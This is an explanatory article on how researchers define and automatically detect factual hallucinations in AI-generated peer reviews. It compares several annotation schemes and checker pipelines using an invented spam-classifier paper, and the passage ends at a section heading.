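# Defining and detecting factual hallucination in AI-generated reviews and other text about documents

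## Reviews, claims and the documents they describe

In research on artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a confident statement in machine-generated text that is false or has no basis. Some of that text describes a particular document, as a summary of a news article or a peer review does. In a peer review, a researcher assesses a colleague's paper before a conference or journal decides whether to publish it. A reader can check statements about a document against the document itself. This is difficult because papers are long, reviewers mix facts with opinions, and researchers' competing definitions of hallucination range from conservative to broad.

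Most of the evidence on reviews comes from machine learning conferences. One of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), makes its reviews public. Reviewers in the field also quickly adopted large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### The parts of a review

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reproduce the form that reviewers completed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The form opens with a summary that the paper's authors should be able to agree with. The organisers of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tell their own reviewers that this part shows the reviewer has understood the paper. The reviewer then assesses the paper's strengths and weaknesses, covering soundness (whether the evidence and proofs support the conclusions),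 presentation, significance and originality. Next, the reviewer asks the authors about three to five questions, preferably ones whose answers could change the verdict. The reviewer then comments on limitations, gives an overall recommendation from 1 to 6 and rates their own confidence. The remaining fields deal with ethics and conference rules, apart from a final justification that the reviewer writes after the authors have replied.

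In an invented paper, the authors build a classifier that sorts messages into spam and not spam. They base it on a commercial language model and test it on three datasets. The classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the authors count any message that scores above a threshold of 0.2 as spam. In Appendix B, they report one more test, in which they replace the commercial model with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

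A claim is a single statement that a reader can judge on its own. A reviewer's summary might include the claim "The authors test on three datasets," which a reader can check against the paper. If the reviewer lists "Three datasets are too few" as a weakness, that may be an error of judgment, but it doesn't misstate anything in the paper. The reviewer might also ask, "Why did the authors leave out open-weight models?" A question is neither true nor false, but it can have a premise, a statement that must be true for the point to hold. The premise here is that the authors left out open-weight models, and Appendix B shows that this is false. A review comment is any one criticism, question or remark like these, and it may contain several claims.

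The share of checkable material varies from one part of a review to the next, and some of it is implicit. In *HalluPeer*, a collection of reviews for testing error detectors, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) give this mix of factual claims and opinions as one reason why reviews are harder to check than ordinary summaries. A checker must verify the claims about the paper and leave the opinions alone, and the evidence for a single claim may be spread across the methods section, a table and an appendix.

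### What a false claim costs authors and editors

Authors answer a review in a rebuttal, and an area chair, the conference's equivalent of a journal editor, weighs both and recommends acceptance or rejection. The organisers of CoRL, a robotics conference, say the rebuttal is primarily for correcting factual inaccuracies in reviews, and they limit it to one page. Suppose a reviewer complains that the invented paper has no test on an open-weight model. The authors must use part of their page to point to the test in Appendix B. The area chair must then open the appendix or decide whom to believe, and an area chair who does neither may count a weakness that does not exist. Lin and colleagues list similar cases, such as a review that misreports a result or complains that a baseline (a standard method for comparison) is missing when the paper includes it.

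Conferences now punish such errors. At ICML 2026, reviewers were responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they had used, and could face disciplinary action for hallucinated content. ICLR (2025), in *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*, treated very poor reviews with false claims as a breach of its code of ethics, and told authors who received them to send evidence confidentially to the area chairs. The 2026 guidelines for CVPR, a computer vision conference, make the most careful distinction. Reviewers can have all their own submissions rejected if they make demonstrable factual errors about a paper's methods or results that point to superficial reading, but not if they hold a different technical opinion or miss a minor detail.

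The line is still awkward to apply. Under the ICML rules that Kim and colleagues reproduce, reviewers had to read the body of a paper but not its appendices. A reviewer who wrote that the invented paper had no open-weight test could have done all the required reading and still been wrong.

### How language models entered reviewing

Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and on machine-written imitations, then ran it on samples of later reviews. It classed 2 of 1,937 ICLR reviews from 2022 as AI-generated, and none from 2023. The share rose to 7% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. For the journal *Nature Communications*, it reached 12% in 2025.

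It is not obvious what such percentages measure. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took reviews that people had written by 2017 and had LLMs polish the language. Two commercial detectors classified 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished reviews as AI-written, although the content came from people. The researchers therefore distrust a widely repeated estimate by the detection company Pangram Labs that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. Shen and Wang expect their own percentages to understate a different quantity, the share of reviews with any AI help.

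The alternative is to ask reviewers whether they used an LLM. In a survey by Kim and colleagues, 662 of 1,311 ICML 2026 reviewers (50.5%) reported using one at some point in the review process. Of those users, 73.8% had it edit or polish their own text and 66.5% used it to understand the paper. The 50.5% figure is rough because it comes from self-reports by a small part of a pool of nearly 18,000 reviewers, and the survey excluded people whom the organisers had caught breaking a ban on LLMs.

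The kind of help a reviewer gets from an LLM affects where a false claim can come from. The LLM may write the whole review from the paper and the reviewing guidelines. In an intermediate arrangement that Saha and colleagues simulated, it used the paper to expand a reviewer's key points. The points averaged 163 words and the resulting reviews 679, so the reviews could include many statements that no human made. An LLM asked only to polish a review could also add new material when the user uploaded the paper too or did not tell it to preserve the content. A reviewer who uses an LLM only to explain a difficult paper may repeat its mistake in their own words, and people also misread papers without any help. A detector of AI text therefore cannot determine whether a sentence is right about the paper.

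Some conferences have themselves introduced LLMs into peer review. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that AAAI added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 meeting. The organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, designed a 2026 experiment that offers some reviewers an LLM inside the reviewing website. The resulting reviews may well be good. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than strong, well-paid human ones on every measure they could construct. But a better review can still contain a false claim, so its claims need to be checked even if its overall rating is high.

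### Faithful to the document, true of the world

A claim about a document can be faithful, meaning that the document supports it, and it can be true of the world. Some claims meet only one of these standards. Suppose the invented paper contains the false statement that nobody has built such a classifier before. A summary that repeats this as fact is faithful to the paper but false. Now suppose a reviewer objects that another team published the same method in 2019. Nothing in the paper supports the objection, but it may be true, and pointing out such things is a large part of what conferences want expert reviewers for. The organisers of CVPR require anyone who writes that the work "has been done before" to supply specific references, because that claim has to be checked outside the paper.

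The usual vocabulary for these cases comes from research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez and colleagues (2020) studied systems that write a one-sentence summary of a news article in new words. They called a hallucination intrinsic when the system garbles information in the source, and extrinsic when it adds information that a reader could not directly infer from the source. Later writers commonly define the intrinsic kind as a contradiction of the source. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of an article about an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and a summary that mentions a flood that is not in the article contains an extrinsic one.

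Maynez and colleagues found intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were also factually wrong. Treating every addition as an error would therefore rarely have been wrong for those systems. That result does not carry over to reviews, where a competent critic adds outside knowledge on purpose. Even in summaries, some additions were correct. Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, use the term "factual hallucination" for content that is absent from the source but correct, and they suggest that it could make a summary better. Other people use the same term for a false statement of fact, which is nearly the opposite. Lin and colleagues also consider the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" too coarse for reviews, where many errors concern a specific number or attribute a result to the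 wrong source.

It is often easier to classify a claim by whether the document supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open. The invented paper supports "The authors test on three datasets," contradicts "The authors set the threshold at 0.5," and leaves open "Training took four days," assuming it gives no training time anywhere. A contradicted claim corresponds to an intrinsic hallucination in the later sense, and the older terms class an open claim as extrinsic. The relation alone does not show whether an open claim is false.

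A document can support a claim without stating it word for word. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a system that correctly wrote of three fugitives although the article never states the number; a reader can work it out from the events. Computer scientists call this kind of support entailment. Maynez and colleagues found that measures of entailment tracked human judgments of faithfulness more closely than two standard scores of a summary's similarity to a reference text.

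Under this scheme, the verdict on a claim of absence depends on how much of the document the person or program checking it has seen. "The authors give no training time" is supported if the paper never states one, but confirming that requires going through the whole text. "The authors test no open-weight model" looks just as well supported to someone who has only the main text, but Appendix B contradicts it.

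### The basic measures

A checker is a system that takes a document and a claim and returns a verdict on whether the claim holds. As a hypothetical example, suppose somebody runs a checker on 1,000 claims from reviews and already knows which are false.

| | False claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the claim | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Checker passes the claim | 20 | 810 | 830 |
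| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all claims that are false, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of false claims that the checker flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that it wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half of the flagged claims are therefore correct, even though the checker's recall and false positive rate look good.

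Precision falls further when errors are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 claims were false instead of 100, a checker with the same recall and false positive rate would flag 8 false claims and 99 correct ones, a precision of about 7%. False positives also add up when many items are checked. Saha and colleagues calculate that at NeurIPS 2025, which had over 75,000 reviews, an AI-text detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% could lead to 75 wrongful accusations of misconduct, and one with a rate of 3% could lead to 2,250.

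Many checkers return a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a claim is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Since AUROC does not depend on how common false claims are, a checker can have a high AUROC and still have poor precision on material with few errors.

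All of these measures presuppose that somebody knows which claims are false, and experts disagree about that. Kappa measures agreement between two labellers after removing what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the columns of the table are one expert's labels and the rows are another's, the two agree on 80 + 810 of the 1,000 claims, or 89%. But one expert calls 10% of the claims false and the other 17%, and two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.83 of them, or 76.4%. Kappa is then (0.890 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), about 0.53.

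## Definitions of a hallucinated claim, from conservative to broad

Researchers usually define what counts as a hallucination in guidelines for human annotators or in a prompt for a language model. A conservative definition covers only clear false statements of fact about the document. A broad definition also covers unsupported claims, false premises or misreadings (false claims that come from misunderstanding or overlooking something in the document). Two teams can therefore agree on what every sentence in the same reviews means and still report very different numbers of hallucinations.

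### False content presented as the paper's own

The most conservative of the recent definitions comes from Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Sem-Detect* presents a detector for AI-written reviews rather than for hallucinations. In an appendix, they tested whether false claims could help identify such reviews. They first used a separate classifier to remove claims that can't be checked against a paper, such as general praise for the writing. For each remaining claim, they gave the claim, the full paper and the full review to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to check claims.

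In their prompt, Duarte and colleagues define a hallucination as false content that the reviewer asserts as if the paper explicitly stated it. They distinguish this from a "possible incorrect claim", where the reviewer may have gone wrong through interpretation, reasoning, assumptions or a view of what authors ought to do. The judge labels hallucinations CONTRADICTED and everything else PASS, so a claim that passes may still be wrong. The judge must pass any claim that could plausibly result from misunderstanding or reasoning.

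The prompt lists these as hallucinations:

- fabricated names, acronyms or expansions of acronyms
- invented methods, stages, datasets or definitions
- statements that the authors introduce, define or use a thing that does not exist
- wrong numbers, but only under three conditions: the number is critical to the method or experiments, the reviewer treats it as something the paper says, and the paper explicitly gives another value

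Suppose a reviewer of the invented spam paper writes, "The authors set the threshold at 0.5." The reviewer presents the number as a fact, but the paper explicitly gives 0.2. The threshold determines which messages count as spam, so it is probably critical, and the judge should flag the claim. The judge would probably not flag a wrong figure for the number of computers the authors used.

The label CONTRADICTED is a little misleading, because even this definition includes some unsupported claims. If a reviewer makes up a dataset and attributes it to the paper, the claim counts, although no sentence in the paper contradicts it. The published prompt is abridged, and the full version may settle some of the difficulties below.

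### Claims that the paper does not support

For HalluPeer, Lin and colleagues call a claim hallucinated if the paper does not support it or if it is incorrect with respect to the paper. They exclude tone and opinions, such as whether a paper is highly novel. Including unsupported claims makes this definition much broader. If a paper does not include a training time, "Training took four days" is a hallucination even if it is true.

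They sort hallucinations into nine categories adapted from earlier work on general text. Two of these, wrong numbers and wrong names or noun phrases, overlap with the list in the Sem-Detect prompt. Three others cover claims that start from accurate information but stretch it too far (overgeneralization), exaggerate it (hyperbole), or draw a conclusion it does not support (reasoning error). The Sem-Detect judge would have to accept many of these claims as products of reasoning.

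In one of the overgeneralizations HalluPeer found in real NeurIPS 2024 reviews, the reviewer praised a paper by saying its findings applied broadly wherever people combine generative models with federated learning, a way of training one model across many devices without pooling their data. The paper's experiments covered only diffusion models, which generate images. HalluPeer classifies the reviewer's sentence as a hallucination, though many readers would call it a generous opinion.

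Lin and colleagues are not fully consistent about what counts as hallucination. In their discussion of limitations, they restrict it to "factual inconsistency" with the submission, which seems to mean only contradiction. Their prompts for LLM judges use a broader definition, "unsupported by, or incorrect relative to", and the verdicts are based on that definition.

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly broad definition for ReviewFact, a collection of review comments with expert labels. It counts as a factual error any statement about the reviewed paper that the paper does not support. It takes four types of factual error from ReviewCritique, an earlier collection in which experts annotated reviews sentence by sentence.

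| Type | Meaning | Example for the invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The comment misreads what the authors do or claim | "Messages that score above 0.2 count as safe" |
| Neglect | The comment denies something that the paper clearly contains | "The authors test no open-weight model" |
| Unstated statement | The comment makes a claim about the paper without any basis in the text | "Training took four days" |
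| Inaccurate summary | The comment misstates the paper's content or contribution | "The main contribution is a new collection of spam messages" |

Their annotation guidelines exclude errors of judgment from the definition. These include unreasonable requests, excessive harshness, disagreements about knowledge in the field, and mistakes about importance, scope or novelty. They also include mistakes about other papers that the authors cite.

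This boundary is workable but not sharp. Two members of the team independently applied the guidelines to 178 comments that experts had judged incorrect, and agreed with a kappa of 0.70 on whether the error was factual. In 17 cases, one called the error factual and the other called it a matter of judgment. Both had the experts' written reasons, so the distinction would probably be harder to draw for someone with only the comment and the paper.

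### False premises

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) checks the premises of a criticism as well as the criticism itself. It divides a review into points, each a single weakness or question that makes sense on its own. A question is misinformed if the reviewed paper already answers it. A weakness is misinformed if it is incorrect or contains an incorrect premise.

They began by having annotators score each weakness as a whole. The scores diverged when a weakness mixed true and false premises, or had a false premise that the reviewer never stated, because annotators gave the premises different weight. For weaknesses that come with supporting reasons, Ryu and colleagues therefore had annotators score every premise from 1 to 5 and treated scores of 1 or 2 as false. If $s_1, \ldots, s_k$ are the scores of the premises, the weakness escapes the label "misinformed" only when

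$$\min(s_1, \ldots, s_k) \ge 3$$

Suppose a reviewer writes, "The results will be hard to reproduce, because the authors test only a commercial model." The stated premise, that the authors test only a commercial model, gets a 1 because Appendix B contradicts it. The comment also relies on two unstated premises. The first, that companies change their models without notice, gets a 4. The second, that results from a changing model are hard to reproduce, gets a 5. The lowest score is 1, so the comment is misinformed.

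Under this rule, an annotator's mistake about one premise can change the verdict on the whole comment. The researchers therefore also tried a weighted average, with premise weights from 0 (for trivial truths) to 2. In the example, weights of 2, 1 and 0 give an average of (2 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 0 × 5) / 3 = 2, so the comment is still misinformed. Weights of 1, 2 and 0 give an average of 3, and the comment passes if the cut-off is unchanged.

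Annotators also choose whether to judge each premise against the submitted paper, their own knowledge or a paper that the reviewer refers to. If a weakness has no supporting reasons, they always judge it against the submitted paper.

ReviewScore can classify an error of judgment as a factual one. Ryu and colleagues rebuild each argument so that its premises logically imply its conclusion, which often requires adding a premise. Suppose the reviewer writes, "The authors test on only three datasets, so they have not shown that the classifier works." The rebuilt argument needs a linking premise, such as "Three datasets cannot show that a classifier works." If annotators reject that premise, the comment is classified as misinformed. Under the ReviewFact guidelines, the same mistake would be an error of judgment, because the reviewer counted the datasets correctly.

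*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which shares its lead author with ReviewScore, later used a similar definition to train an AI reviewer. It calls a review point sound exactly when its premises are correct, judged by either the paper under review or knowledge of the field. An LLM judge gives each point 0 for unsound, 1 for uncertain or 2 for sound, and only a 2 counts as sound. *PaperCritic* scores whether the point matters separately, so a reviewer who correctly identifies a trivial flaw has made a sound point but not a substantive one.

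A middle score passes in ReviewScore, which is meant to find bad comments, but fails in PaperCritic, which is meant to reward good ones. A point that PaperCritic rejects is therefore not necessarily false, so the number of rejected points is not a count of hallucinations.

### Six statements under five definitions

The six statements in the next table depend on a few more details about the invented paper. Its classifier beats an older one, and the authors do not discuss whether the commercial model had seen the test messages during training. Such an overlap is a form of data leakage, which makes results look better than they should. The method in the last statement is an older spam filter that the authors never mention, although specialists agree it is a standard baseline.

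"Yes" means the statement counts as an error or, for PaperCritic, that it does not pass as sound. The verdicts come from applying the published wording by hand, and nobody has run the five systems on these statements.

| Statement | Sem-Detect | HalluPeer | ReviewFact | ReviewScore | PaperCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The threshold is 0.5" | Yes, if the threshold is critical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
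| "The authors test no open-weight model" | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Why did the authors choose 0.5?" | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| "The gains come from data leakage" | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the score | Yes, as uncertain |
| "Three datasets are too few" | No | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| "The method is a standard baseline" | No | Yes, read literally | No | No | No |

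ReviewScore and PaperCritic apply to criticisms, and ReviewScore also applies to questions. In those two columns, the false threshold has to be the premise of a complaint, such as "A threshold of 0.5 is too high."

The five definitions are not strictly nested, as the last row shows best. The reviewer's statement there is true and useful, but the paper does not support it, so it fits the wording of the HalluPeer definition. It also fits HalluPeer's "attribution failure" category, which covers information that a reviewer presents as fact without citing a source. This is an awkward result for a definition meant for expert reviews. The ReviewFact definition covers only statements about the paper, so it excludes this one. The two premise-based definitions also exclude it, because they let judges use knowledge of the field.

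The definitions divide differently on the statement about data leakage. The Sem-Detect judge counts it as an assumption, which passes. ReviewFact counts it as an unstated statement because nothing in the paper suggests leakage. ReviewScore counts it as a weakness without supporting reasons, and an annotator who finds nothing for or against it in the paper could reasonably choose the middle score, which passes. If the reviewer had written "The gains might come from data leakage," the statement would be much harder to call false under any of the five definitions. It would be a suspicion that the authors have not ruled out, which is normal in a review.

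### Judging an error by its cause

The Sem-Detect rule for doubtful cases depends on how an error could have arisen, which is rarely clear from the review. A human reviewer might write "The authors test no open-weight model" after skipping Appendix B. An LLM might write it because the user uploaded only the main text, or because it is a common complaint about papers of this kind. The sentence is the same in all three cases, and the judge sees only the paper, the review and the claim.

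The problem affects the example that Duarte and colleagues use to explain hallucination. A reviewer asserts that the authors have not evaluated their method on open-source LLMs, although the paper clearly reports such experiments. That could easily be an oversight. Duarte and colleagues prompt the judge to pass anything that could plausibly come from misunderstanding, so it should apparently pass their own example. The judge should fail it only if overlooking an experiment differs from misunderstanding it, and the published prompt does not make that distinction.

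Taken literally, the rule could exclude most of the items on the prompt's list. A reviewer who gives the threshold as 0.5 may have misread a table. A reviewer who names a dataset that the authors never used may have confused two papers on the same topic. Almost any false statement could result from some misunderstanding, so the outcome depends on how plausible the judge requires that misunderstanding to be, which the prompt doesn't specify.

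Lin and colleagues report a real case in which the two halves of the prompt conflict. A NeurIPS 2024 reviewer quoted two sentences from a paper and complained that they contradicted each other, because both mentioned a "minimax" strategy but for different kinds of game. In the paper, the first sentence has "maximax", so there is no contradiction. The judge has good grounds to flag the claim, because the misquotation clearly presents false content as the paper's own, but also good grounds to pass it, because it is the kind of slip a tired reader makes.

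The other definitions avoid this difficulty. Lin and colleagues told the LLMs that drew up the detailed HalluPeer categories to rely on patterns visible in the review's text and to leave out intent and causes. Two of the ReviewFact types, misunderstanding and neglect, have names that suggest a cause, but a comment that denies something the paper contains is an error in ReviewFact regardless of why the reviewer made it.

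The choice could greatly affect how many errors are counted. In the part of ReviewFact that covers natural language processing (research on how computers handle human language), misunderstanding and neglect account for 294 of 308 factual errors. A judge who accepts every plausible misreading could therefore accept nearly everything the experts marked as false.

There is still a good case for the rule. Duarte and colleagues start from the view that human reviewers may legitimately misinterpret parts of a paper, and they cite the ICLR policy on false claims. If a flag can lead to an accusation of misconduct, the reviewer should get the benefit of the doubt. The CVPR guidelines spare reviewers who miss a minor detail, presumably for the same reason. The rule also suited the researchers' question, which was whether AI reviews contain more made-up content than human ones. Counting ordinary misreadings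 would have obscured that comparison.

These are strong reasons to demand clear evidence before flagging a claim, but a judge could be just as cautious without guessing what the reviewer was thinking. The judge could ask whether any passage in the paper might lead a careful reader to the claim. In the invented paper, a confused reviewer would have an excuse that anyone can verify if 0.5 were the cut-off in some other test, but not if 0.5 appeared nowhere. Claims that something is missing would still be in dispute under this version of the rule, because silence in the main text may have misled the reviewer.

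### Claims that something is missing

The invented case of Appendix B closely resembles one in ReviewFact. A reviewer complained that a study would be hard to reproduce because the authors had tested only Gopher, a language model that did not seem to be publicly available. But section 5.6 of the paper refers to an appendix with results from another model, OPT-6B, which the authors used so that others could reproduce the technique with public material. The experts labelled the comment a factual error.

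That verdict is easy to defend because the main text pointed to the appendix. Without such a pointer, it would be less clear what the reviewer did wrong, since some conferences do not require reviewers to read appendices. The comment would still be false about the paper as a whole. Under the ReviewFact guidelines, a denial counts as neglect only if the paper "clearly contains" the missing item, and annotators must decide whether one paragraph in an appendix is clear enough. A definition would be easier to apply if it specified which parts of the document count.

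Reviewers also claim that something is absent without using words like "no" or "missing". Lin and colleagues describe a reviewer who wrote that a figure in a paper on image editing showed only the addition of a single object, which meant that it showed no other edits. The figure also showed a changed background and the removal of a man.

Vague words make such claims harder to judge. "The authors do little testing on open-weight models" might be fair even if Appendix B contains one test. Song and colleagues have an LLM split comments from natural-science reviews into premises. To reduce vagueness, the LLM must state exactly what is missing rather than how much, and put words such as "limited" or "insufficient" into separate premises marked as opinions. The factual part is then easy to check, although the reviewer may have cared more about the opinion.

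Definitions that rely on support have a different problem with correct complaints about missing information. An annotator who looks for a passage that supports "The authors give no training time" will find none, and could then label the complaint as unsupported. Song and colleagues had a related problem when they asked a checker whether a paper supported each premise, because the checker marked details that the paper never mentions as false. For the natural-science reviews, they asked instead whether the paper contradicted the premise. Their written definition therefore covers more than their checker tests for on those reviews.

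### Questions with false premises

The question about the threshold is also based on a real one, from another NeurIPS 2024 review. The reviewer asked why the authors had chosen a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.7 or some other value, but the authors had set it at 0.2. Lin and colleagues counted this as a hallucinated number, though they noted that strict judgments often exclude questions.

Excluding all questions would be hard to justify. The reviewer could have worded the question as a statement, "The authors do not explain why they chose 0.5," which contains the same mistake and needs the same reply. Duarte and colleagues extract questions along with other claims, but their published prompt has no rule for them. One of its conditions for wrong numbers is that the reviewer presents the number as a fact stated in the paper. Someone who asks why the authors chose 0.5 takes the number for granted,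 and a judge could argue either way about whether that counts as presenting it as a fact stated in the paper.

ReviewScore has a different gap because it tests a question only by whether the paper already answers it. If a reviewer asks why the threshold is 0.5 and the paper sets it to 0.2, the paper will not explain why it is 0.5. Read strictly, the definition therefore does not flag the question. An annotator might reasonably reply that the paper does answer it by giving the correct value, but the definition does not require that reading.

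Strictly speaking, the question "Did the authors test an open-weight model?" has no false premise, because a person can ask it without assuming either answer. ReviewScore still classes it as misinformed, since Appendix B contains the answer. Song and colleagues would also count it as an error, because they treat a question of this form as presupposing that the test was not run. This is a guess about what the reviewer believed, though usually a fair one, because reviewers rarely ask about something they have already found. "Misinformed" seems a better word than "hallucinated" here, since the reviewer has asserted nothing false.

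### Overstatements that begin in the paper

Lin and colleagues checked real reviews that their detector had flagged and found false alarms in which the reviewer had quoted an exaggerated or unsupported claim from the paper itself.

Suppose the abstract of the invented paper contains the sentence "Our classifier works in any language," but all three datasets are in English. A reviewer then writes in the summary, "The classifier works in any language." The abstract supports this claim but the experiments do not, so the verdict depends on which part of the paper the checker consults. The claim should pass under the Sem-Detect prompt because the paper explicitly states it. A ReviewScore annotator who judges the sentence as a premise and looks at the datasets could reasonably call it false.

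Whether a claim counts as hallucinated depends partly on who is making it. "The authors say that the classifier works in any language" is true of a paper that makes that claim. Reviewers often leave out the first four words in a summary, where readers understand that the position is the authors'. If the same sentence appears under strengths, the reviewer is endorsing the claim and has missed a problem with the evidence. Under weaknesses, the reviewer may be repeating the claim in order to attack it, and flagging the sentence would penalise a valid criticism. A checker cannot tell these cases apart unless it knows where the sentence appears in the review.

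The case is simpler when the reviewer adds the exaggeration. Lin and colleagues cite a review claiming that a method beats the state of the art on every benchmark in the paper. The paper made that claim for three benchmarks, and on others it compared the method only with other versions of itself.

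## How automated checkers compare a claim with a document

Automated checkers mostly follow the same steps, whichever definition of hallucination they use. A checker splits a text into claims, drops those that nobody could check, looks for evidence in the document and gives each remaining claim a verdict. Some checkers then combine the verdicts into a score for the whole text.

### From a review to a score

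*Peerispect* (Ghorbanpour, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes peer reviews through these steps. Suppose a reviewer of the invented spam paper writes, "The paper reads well, but the authors test no open-weight model, so the gains might disappear when the company updates its product." The tool splits the sentence into short claims that make sense on their own, replacing words like "its" with what they refer to. A classifier then drops opinions such as "The paper reads well," leaving the claim about open-weight models and perhaps the one about disappearing gains.

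The tool also removes hedging words at this stage, so "The gains might disappear" could become "The gains will disappear," which nothing in the paper supports. A checker with a broad definition of hallucination could then flag a claim the reviewer never made.

Splitting can lose claims too. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, a later paper from largely the same team, compared several language models at this step using F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

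$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Qwen3-4B, a small model chosen partly because of cost, had an F1 of 0.707, against 0.915 for GPT-5-mini. Its precision was 0.889, so its recall must have been roughly 0.59, which means about four in ten claims never reached the checker.

They also had an LLM sort 800 review claims into 444 factual and 356 subjective ones. When two LLMs gave verdicts on all 800, a person had to settle disagreements on 41.4% of the factual claims and 38.2% of the subjective ones, so dropping the subjective claims does not remove the hard cases.

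Peerispect finds evidence by splitting the paper into fixed-length passages and searching for those closest in meaning to the claim. A second model reranks the results, and the top three passages go to an LLM, which labels the claim supported, partially supported, contradicted or undetermined.

Ghorbanpour and colleagues tested this on 500 claims they had taken from 50 papers, so the right verdict was always "supported". In every set-up, the search found the original passages for fewer than half of the claims, yet one set-up reached 90.5% accuracy. The same point can appear more than once in a paper, so other passages may have supported many of the claims. The LLM may also have been lenient, which the test could not detect because a checker that approved every claim would have scored 100%.

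The last step turns verdicts into a score. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used version for biographies written by LLMs. They split each biography into atomic facts, meaning short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. If $A$ is the set of facts in a text and $C$ is the source, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of facts in } A}$$

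ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. The formula weights every fact equally, so in a review, misstating the number of computers would count as much as falsely claiming that an experiment is missing.

Failing any text with at least one flagged claim can fail many accurate texts, because the checker's mistakes accumulate across claims. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and its mistakes are independent. It would then fail $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%, of reviews that contain 30 claims, all of them correct.

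### Why a few passages cannot confirm an absence

Suppose the search returns three passages for the claim "The authors test no open-weight model." If one of them is the paragraph in Appendix B that describes such a test, the checker can mark the claim as contradicted without reading the rest of the paper. If all three describe the commercial model, they are consistent with the claim, but the verdict should be "undetermined" because the search may have missed the appendix. More passages about the commercial model would not help, because the checker has to cover every place where a test of an open-weight model could appear.

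Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, state this as a condition on scope. Let $S(q)$ be everything the question covers and $S(E)$ everything the evidence covers completely. If the evidence contains no sign of the thing in question, a checker may conclude that it is absent only when

$$S(q) \subseteq S(E)$$

Their example is whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has a certain phrase in its title. A complete index of the whole conference can rule out such a paper, but the top 20 search results can't, and neither can a complete index of the main track, because it leaves out the other tracks. Three passages from the spam paper are like the search results, and its main text without the appendices is like the index of the main track.

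They then tested three fairly small models on 5,000 synthetic questions. In half of the questions, the evidence was incomplete or covered the wrong scope, so the correct answer was "unknown". With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" to 37% of these, Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41% and Gemma-4-12B to 76%. Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced these rates to 28%, 12% and 25%, respectively.

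The models did worst when they had to infer from the kind of source that a list was partial. Even with the rule in the prompt, none of them got more than 28% of those cases right. An LLM has to make a similar inference when a prompt presents three retrieved passages simply as "the evidence". Larger models may do better, but it would be sensible to tell any model that the passages are only a selection.

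A checker can also make the opposite mistake and treat a claim as contradicted when the evidence just doesn't mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which describes an encyclopedia drawn from an LLM's own knowledge, includes a fact-checking prompt that requires the verdict "insufficient", never "refuted", in such cases. Without this rule, a naive judge overcounts false claims.

The rule works for a claim like "Training took four days," but a judge who applies it mechanically to a correct complaint that the paper omits something will call the evidence insufficient, even when given the whole paper.

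People can also have trouble finding the evidence they need to check a claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported in biographies from the search engine Perplexity. Seven were errors that someone could find only by reading an entire Wikipedia page, such as a film role that the page did not list. Three were the annotators' own mistakes. In one, Perplexity correctly wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*, but the annotators missed the evidence, which was on the page about *Românul* rather than the page about Arbore.

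One compromise is to start with passages and open the full document when necessary. *VERIRAG* (2025), a system for checking claims against scientific studies, has an LLM give a first verdict from snippets and request the full paper if the snippets suggest that it contains the missing evidence. This works if the snippets mention an appendix with further models, but the LLM has no particular reason to request the paper if they describe only the commercial model. Even with the full text, the LLM may overlook an omission, since *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that identifying what is missing from a long text is harder for LLMs than finding what is there.

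### Entailment models

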